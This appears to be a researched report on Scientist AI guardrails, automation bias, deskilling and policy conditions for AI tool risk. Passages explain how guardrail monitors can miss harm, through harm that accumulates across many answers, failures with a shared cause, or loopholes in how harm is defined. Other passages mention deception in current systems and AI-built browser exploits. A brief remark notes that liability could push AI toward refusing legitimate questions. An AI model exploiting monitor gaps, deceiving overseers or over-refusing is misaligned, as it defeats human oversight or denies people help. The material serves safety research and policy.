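Averaging over theories makes the system cautious. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance to a theory that a new drug harms one patient in 1,000, and a 30% chance to a theory that it harms one in five. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.1%. Averaging both gives about 6%, which reflects the uncertainty about which theory is right.

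Developers train today's models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues argue that imitation can give models human drives, and that rewarding approval teaches flattery or worse. Their proposed Scientist AI would therefore have limited goals and means of acting, and only its intelligence would grow. They also claim that more computing power would make it safer, because its training has a single best solution and extra computation brings it closer to that solution. By contrast, they say that more training seems to make deception more likely in current systems.

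*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made the design more precise. Before training, software relabels the data so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat". The model then has to explain why people say things instead of learning to repeat them. The plain form, without "someone wrote that", is used only for measurements, proofs and the like, and for hypotheses whose truth the model must estimate. One part, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses, and another, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to them.

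The main safety rule is that, in training, developers may never score the Predictor on what happened after people used its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, so a forecast that caused a bank run could not improve its score in that training run. This rule is stricter than the one for Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, which learns from real results, but only when nobody has read the answer.

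The bank still poses a problem, because more than one forecast would be accurate if published. In the 2026 design, separate software chooses between them using written rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast that makes serious harm less likely. Under that rule, it would publish the 5% forecast. That seems right, but it is a policy choice, and whoever writes the rule decides which accurate forecast the public gets.

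### How the guardrail would work

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, wants to use the Scientist AI first as a guardrail on other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely it is to cause a specified harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the risk is too high. The same check can apply to the Scientist AI's own answers. The software withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with withholding it.

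Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of a disaster by more than 1.5. It would block an answer that raises the chance from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, which roughly doubles the odds, and allow one that raises the odds by 10%. But 100 answers that each raise the odds by 10% would together multiply them by nearly 14,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 1.4%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up in this way, and say that anyone deploying the system would have to check the total separately.

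People also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the designers, and say that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI.

### How far the safety proof goes

The 2026 paper contains a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much of the named harm even with the guardrail in place. Take all the untrained Predictors with roughly the same amount of error, and let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group. Let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most

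*C* × *R*.

If one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Tests could show that *R* is too large, but Bengio and colleagues accept that tests alone can't show it is small.

They expect *R* to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot that talks to 100 users, with 100 risky moments in each user's conversations. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, it would approve all 10,000 with probability 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

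That picture is still misleading, because a guardrail's failures can share a cause. If the training data contained nothing about how chatbots can feed a delusion, the guardrail might miss all 10,000 moments for that reason. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the Predictor's answers would still match what the data supported. It also doesn't cover harms that need only one bad answer, such as a correct recipe for a poison.

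Another difficulty is making sure that a system's answers match the information inside it, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a system trained with rewards for true answers may still answer dishonestly in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI has to reach its conclusions through explanations in ordinary language, which people can inspect. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network has learned may never appear in words.

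### What Bengio's method doesn't prevent

None of this stops a person from using an honest answer to do harm. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that bad actors could put a Scientist AI in the same kind of loop that lets a chatbot act, turning it into an agent without safeguards and giving it a goal such as building a new weapon. The 2026 safety case explicitly excludes misuse.

In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said the guarantee is that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord". He now thinks a small group using AI to take power is probably more likely than humans losing control to machines, partly because he sees a way to prevent that loss of control. He wants international agreements under which countries would develop AI safely, share its benefits, and promise not to use it to dominate others.

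He also told Wiblin that he plans an agentic version. Once people have an honest predictor, they can ask it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and then have software take the best one. A commenter in an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had raised much the same point as an objection, noting that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a player once someone treats the move it grades highest as its move.

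### LawZero's money and results

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it began with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by that August. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. That is a large sum for a nonprofit laboratory, but training a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview.

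The results so far are mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out what the relabelling software must do but doesn't supply a finished method. LawZero's research page also lists an experiment in which existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity while the models read a particular sentence. The experiment is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it didn't test Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

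Some critics think Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are moving so fast. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that a system that can't act will always be a weaker scientist. For example, data may show that patients who take a drug die more often, perhaps because doctors give it to the sickest people. Finding out usually takes an experiment. A reader replied that a model can learn a lot about causes from the way people write about them. It can also propose the experiment for a person to run, as Bengio and colleagues intend, so the objection is more about how fast such a system can do science than whether it can.

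### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

Even an honest system makes mistakes, and the person reading its answers is supposed to catch them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite good reason to doubt it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%.

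These doctors were free to ignore the advice, and many must have known enough to reject it. The experiment was small, and half the cases contained an error, a far higher rate than a doctor would see with a good current model. So it shows how people respond to errors, but not how much harm such errors do in ordinary practice.

Rarer errors may be harder to catch, because people stop looking for them. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers a month and gets 50 wrong. An alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so ten get through. A better AI gets only five wrong, but the reviewer has grown used to clicking "approve" and catches one. Only four errors now get through, so the weaker review is easy to miss. But if unusual conditions one month cause the AI to make 50 mistakes again, the same reviewer will let 40 through.

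### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also lose the ability to judge an answer on their own. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to point out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

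The drop is surprisingly large given that all the doctors were experienced. But the study was not randomised, and the clinics may have changed in other ways, such as by becoming busier. It is therefore weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose, though it is a good reason to run a proper trial.

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group, those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on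 the quiz than those who had it write the code.

The design of the tool also seems to matter. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI, and they didn't realise they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with their teachers instead of full solutions. They did 127% better in practice and no worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

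Losing a skill to a machine is often harmless. Few people can still do long division quickly, but this rarely matters because calculators are reliable. The loss is dangerous when an institution relies on a person's approval as its safeguard, because the approval is only as reliable as the person's own judgement. Losing the skill also gives a company another reason to stop paying for review.

### Which answers can people check?

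How much skill a reviewer needs depends on the kind of answer. A formal proof is written so that a simple program can check every step. If the program accepts it, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether or not the system that wrote the proof was honest. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, but that statement may be one line out of 100,000.

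Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and some kinds of programming. In those fields, checking an answer takes almost no time or money, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each often settles only part of the question.

| Answer | How someone could check it | What could still be wrong |
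|---|---|---|
| Two primes whose product is a given number | Multiply them | Almost nothing |
| A formal proof | Run a proof-checking program | The statement may not be the one people wanted |
| A computer program | Run tests | Cases that the tests left out |
| A new drug | Trials lasting years | Rare or late side effects |
| An economic policy | Adopt it and wait | It may be impossible to tell what caused the result |

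Economic policy is close to the worst case for checking whether an AI's advice worked. Suppose a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an AI recommends a reform that would add half a point. It would take about 64 years of data to pin down average growth to within half a point even if nothing else changed, and over that time almost everything else would. The AI's forecast would also affect the result, since businesses would invest more if they believed it.

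People can sometimes judge an AI's advice by comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a funder who asks an oracle to pick the best research project should also fund one chosen at random, then judge the oracle by how much better its choice did. A government could try the AI's reform in 20 towns and compare them with 20 others. That works for a job-training scheme, but a country can't try out a new currency or an interest rate in 20 towns. Asking a second AI is cheaper, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because different models often make the same mistakes.

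Most plans mix parts that are easy to check with parts that aren't. If a finance minister asks the AI to design a new tax system, officials can confirm in an afternoon that the bands add up and the law is consistent, but they can't confirm its assumption about how many people will work less or move abroad. That assumption may be a single number on page 90. A minister who hears that the plan passed every check may not ask which parts nobody could check.

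## Which conditions make such tools dangerous, and what can change them?

No matter how carefully engineers design a tool AI, some people will act on its bad advice and others will use its good advice to do harm. The amount of damage depends largely on five conditions outside the tool, all of which people can change to some extent.

| Condition | More dangerous when | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
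| Speed of spread against adaptation time | An ability reaches everyone before institutions have prepared for it | Earlier warning, delayed release, quicker preparation |
| Access | Many would-be attackers have the tool, or only one powerful group does | Vetting, licences, competition, public ownership |
| Offence-defence balance | Attackers gain more from the tool than defenders do | Faster repairs, extra layers of defence, help for weak organisations |
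| Replacement of people | Work disappears faster than workers can move, or nobody can still check the answers | Income support, training, spending on services that need people |
| Reversibility | The damage lasts, or nobody can go back to the old way of working | Backups, stockpiles, changes made in stages |

The conditions affect one another. For example, rapid spread matters less if people can easily undo the damage.

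### Will AI take decades to spread?

The best-known argument that society will have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think AI could change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. A new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes an economy, as the example of law shows.

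1. **Invention.** Researchers train a model that can pass the bar exam.
2. **Innovation.** A company turns the model into a product that lawyers can rely on. This is harder than it sounds, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.
3. **Adoption.** Lawyers learn what the product does well and where it fails.
4. **Diffusion.** Firms change how they organise and charge for work, and courts change their rules.

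A better model does little to speed up the last two stages. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the downsides of the delay.

In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Access to a tool is a poor guide to how much people use it. According to the newsletter, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

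The economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits this view, since AI has had little visible effect on national productivity or on most companies' profits. But some effects don't require all four stages. A firm can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything else, which may be why young workers' jobs have changed before the wider economy. Discoveries can also take effect almost at once. Google and Mozilla, for example, began moving away from a common encryption standard within two days of an official warning.

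One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions now looks weaker. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In 2026, AI persuaded people to give about three times as much of a bonus to charity as professional canvassers did. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed. AI persuasion has also had little visible effect on elections, which supports their broader point that an ability is separate from its effects on society.

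Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is right unless a sharp break occurs, such as AI that improves itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The objection seems correct, but it matters less for destabilisation, which depends on whether institutions can keep up.

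A more serious difficulty is that attackers can skip most of the stages. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the job market slowly but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce or wait for a court to change its rules, so the speed limits that delay AI's benefits give much less protection against its misuse.

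### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may be available on a good home computer a couple of years later. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

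Toner doubts that governments could indefinitely prevent dangerous AI abilities from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on any given AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

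The buffer depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, lag behind the leading closed ones. The research group Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months in general ability, and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. In late 2026 the overall lag was about three months, but an October report from Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

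These figures are approximate. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, one reader worked out that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind some closed models of similar ability and eight or nine months behind others. The buffer can also be longer than the public lag if a company discovers an ability in an unreleased model and warns defenders privately.

Suppose a country's water companies need 18 months to secure their computers against a new kind of attack, and the first open model capable of it will appear six months after the first closed one. The table adds one measure at a time.

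| Measures so far | Months of warning | Months needed | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Tests predict the ability six months early | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Developers also delay open versions by three months | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Water companies also finish in 14 months | 15 | 14 | none |

Mosca's inequality makes the same kind of comparison for encryption. The measures close the gap here only in combination. Toner supports better forecasting and short delays to release, and wants governments to use the time gained to prepare, for example by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

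In some cases the buffer is far shorter than six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix points to the flaw it repairs, so users are at risk until the update reaches them. Delivering updates sooner would help here, since delaying the next open model would come too late.

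Toner herself isn't confident that buffers will be enough. If several dangerous abilities arrived at once during an economic or political crisis, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. A new technique could also, without warning, greatly improve the hacking ability of models people have already downloaded.

### Who gains when both sides do more?

A buffer is most useful if extra effort helps defenders more than attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures this balance by dividing what the defender has invested by the least an attacker would have to invest to reach a given level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. The paper finds that the balance can change as both sides invest more, first in the attacker's favour and then in the defender's, whereas earlier writers often treated it as fixed.

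They illustrate the later stage with a border wall. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader goes through the gap. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, for example, didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of that in its successful 1940 invasion.

Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately with equally good tools. Each has a chance *p* of finding any particular flaw, and the defender fixes everything they find. The attacker can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defender hasn't, so on average they will have

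100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But if a single flaw is enough to break in, the defender is safe only after finding nearly all of them.

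The example assumes that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. If the defender finds 99 flaws and fixes only half of them, an attacker with the same tool will have about 50 to choose from. An organisation that is slow to fix flaws may therefore never reach the stage where better AI helps it.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies are in this position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many such firms have stayed safe because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. If attacking a dental practice takes £5,000 of an expert's time and the practice might pay a £2,000 ransom, the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost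 to £200, it becomes worthwhile even though nothing about the practice has changed.

Programs gain new flaws as developers add features, so defenders never finish fixing them. But an attacker and a defender who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who gets the model first can fix much of what the attacker would have found, which is the main argument for giving defenders early access.

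Defenders also have some control over timing. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that defenders can slow down risky steps, for instance by requiring a person to approve them or by locking an account after suspicious activity. If an intruder has to pass five layers of defence, and each catches half of those who reach it, about three in every 100 attacks will get through. If each layer caught three-quarters, only about three in every 3,200 would. A modest improvement at each layer can therefore offset a 32-fold rise in the number of attacks.

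Biology may be less favourable to defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Having better AI than attackers may not help defenders much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

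Research meant for defence can also help attackers, so a government has to judge each project by its effect on both attackers and defenders. It doesn't have to settle which side is ahead overall, because, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues, the goal is to move the balance further towards defence whichever side has the advantage.

### The access dilemma

Giving more people a powerful tool raises the chance that at least one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe, while limiting it to fewer people makes coups and other abuses of power easier. Anyone deciding who gets access therefore has to trade one danger against the other.

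Aguirre thinks developers should face strong restrictions on what they release to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards from an open model. *Keep the Future Human* also questions whether open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems even though free ones have existed for decades. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a free alternative can limit what a dominant company charges even if few people use it.

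Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the restrictions themselves. If a country relied on keeping dangerous models out of circulation, one breakthrough that made them cheap to train could overwhelm it, because it would have few other defences. Enforcement would also tend to expand from open models to paid services, and perhaps to the movement of researchers.

Their historical example is encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, arguing that criminals would use it to escape the police. Courts and officials later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have a similar history. They have long been better than people at some kinds of search and have been free to download, yet became mainly a tool for defenders.

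Wide access turned out well in those cases, but it may not always. Encryption protects a bank even if criminals use it too, but a published recipe for a virus gives a hospital no comparable protection. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

AI companies have mostly dealt with the dilemma by releasing models in stages. Anthropic let only vetted organisations use Mythos Preview, the model that found the weakness in HAWK. It has also used AI to find and report flaws in other people's software through Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient on their own. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices also need help, since many are poorly defended.

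The results so far support them. Finding the flaws went well, but only about 4% of those Anthropic reported had a recorded fix. Vetting also means that a company decides whose computers become safer first. A six-month head start helps a software company that can issue a fix within days much more than it helps a hospital that has nobody to install one.

Access to AI can vary by purpose. *Keep the Future Human* suggests tiers based on risk, along with AI that governments or nonprofits develop for the public. Under such a system, anyone could get help with a tax return, but only approved laboratories could get detailed advice on altering viruses.

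### Compute caps and liability

Aguirre's main remedies aim to prevent AGI but would also affect tools. The first is a legal limit on the computing power used to train or run any AI system, with controls built into the hardware. An agency would agree the limits with the countries that signed a treaty, and could lower them as algorithms improved or raise them if researchers could guarantee safety.

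A cap would limit what even a passive tool could do, so it would slow the spread of dangerous abilities whoever was using them. The difficulty, which Toner raises, is that reaching a fixed level of ability takes less and less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and a cap of 10,000 chips is just enough to prevent it today. After ten years, the cap would have to be about ten chips. Inspectors can find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they would struggle to find ten, which could fit in a cupboard.

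The other remedy is strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under the scheme in *Keep the Future Human*, a victim could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could lead to criminal charges.

A company could avoid strict liability by making its AI passive, so companies would have a good reason to sell tools instead of agents. That is part of Aguirre's purpose, but it does little about harm from the tools themselves. Someone injured in an attack that a tool helped to plan would still generally have to prove that the developer was at fault. Extending strict liability to tools would remove that requirement, though cautious companies might then refuse to answer many legitimate questions about medicine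 or chemistry. Both remedies are still proposals, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would work.

### When the tool replaces people

As a tool takes over more work, more people lose income and bargaining power, and fewer can check its answers. Replacement is hard to predict. Narayanan recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology jobs to grow for decades. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would now have a shortage it couldn't quickly fix. This is a good reason to keep training some people in any skill that would take years to rebuild.

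For people who do lose work, Aguirre proposes a universal basic income or a share in assets for everyone. One version in *Keep the Future Human* is a public fund that would use taxes on AI companies to buy shares in them, then pay dividends to citizens. Another would require AI companies to pay the people whose writing and other data they train on.

Alaska offers a small precedent. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. So a government can share out the income from a valuable resource for decades. But the dividend is much too small to live on, so we can learn little from it about how a society would cope if most people depended on such payments.

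An AI fund might not pay much more. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year in profit and the fund owned a tenth of them, it could pay each of 340 million Americans about $290 a year. A full basic income would need far higher profits or much heavier taxes. Countries without large AI companies would find it even harder to raise the money.

Income support would also solve only part of the problem. It would help a redundant translator pay the rent, but it wouldn't restore the leverage that workers have when a government depends on their labour and taxes. A legal right to shares might protect people somewhat better than a benefit that a government can cut in its next budget.

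### Damage that people can undo

Some harms are easier to reverse than others. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, and a bank can restore its accounts from a backup. But nobody can make a leaked secret private again or recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Preparation can determine whether a society suffers a short disruption or a disaster, even when it doesn't make an attack less likely. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computers. If the hospital keeps offline copies of its records and its staff have practised working on paper, it might reopen fully in three days. Without those preparations, the same attack could close departments for six weeks, and some patients would die waiting for treatment.

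*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this capacity to adapt "resilience" and argues that adaptation should complement restrictions on AI's abilities. A major advantage of adaptation is that people don't have to predict the harm correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter notes that few observers foresaw the damage chatbots could do to some users' mental health, while the election manipulation that many expected had not appeared. Offline records, for example, would help a hospital after an attack, a flood or an ordinary software failure.

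Resilience is politically harder to achieve than restriction, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but preparing thousands of hospitals, schools and water companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. The American government has a poor record at that kind of work. Companies also have weak incentives to prepare. According to Murphy and Stone, many sharply increase security spending only after an attack.

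### Three ways to hold the tool

Three simplified worlds with equally capable tools show how the conditions combine. In the first, a single company or government has the only leading model. In the second, anyone can download that model. In the third, everyone can use an ordinary version, but people need a licence to use the model's dangerous abilities.

| Condition | One holder | Open weights | Licensed access |
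|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | As slow as the holder likes, unless someone steals the model | Worldwide within days | Slow for dangerous abilities, until an open model catches up |
| Access | Few attackers, but extreme concentration of power | Many attackers, but nobody can cut off a critic | Fewer attackers, but power for whoever grants licences |
| Offence and defence | Depends on whom the holder helps | Attackers and defenders start together | Defenders can start first |
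| Replacement of people | Customers come to depend on one supplier | Cheap AI competes for work everywhere | Licences can reserve some decisions for people |
| Reversibility | The holder can withdraw a faulty model at once | Nobody can withdraw it | A regulator can suspend a licence, but can't erase what users have learned |

A world where only one group has the tool looks the safest against lone attackers, but it could also be the least prepared. Suppose a company finds that its model can break into hospital computers, tells nobody for two years, and then loses the model to thieves. The hospitals could have spent those two years preparing if they had been warned. A holder that shares its warnings widely would avoid this danger, though it would still have the power that comes from being the only one with the tool.

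Releasing a model's weights openly would make sense if its main uses were teaching, translation and ordinary office work, because competition would keep prices low and no company could cut anyone off. It would be a bad idea if the model could also guide a novice through making a virus. A general AI can do both, so its developer can't easily release only the useful part. Delaying the open release until defenders have dealt with the model's most dangerous abilities would partly solve this, but only if someone uses the delay to prepare.

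The licensed world resembles the "Tool AI Pathway", a scenario from the nonprofit Foresight Institute in which AI systems are powerful but controllable. The institute worked on this scenario and another one with Aguirre and others. Both run to 2035, and the institute offers them as starting points for criticism rather than predictions.

Licences handle the access dilemma better than either extreme, but vetting doesn't catch everyone. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory, who would presumably have qualified for a licence. Any government that wanted to deny the tool to its opponents would also be tempted to take control of the regulator. Courts could limit that danger by hearing appeals, and a second body could share the power to grant licences.

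A licence also protects people only while no open model can do the same work. If a foreign developer releases one six months later, a licensed water company has had only a six-month head start. It would have to spend that time repairing its systems, which takes engineers as well as a list of flaws. A country might therefore get more protection from paying for those engineers than from tightening the licensing rules.
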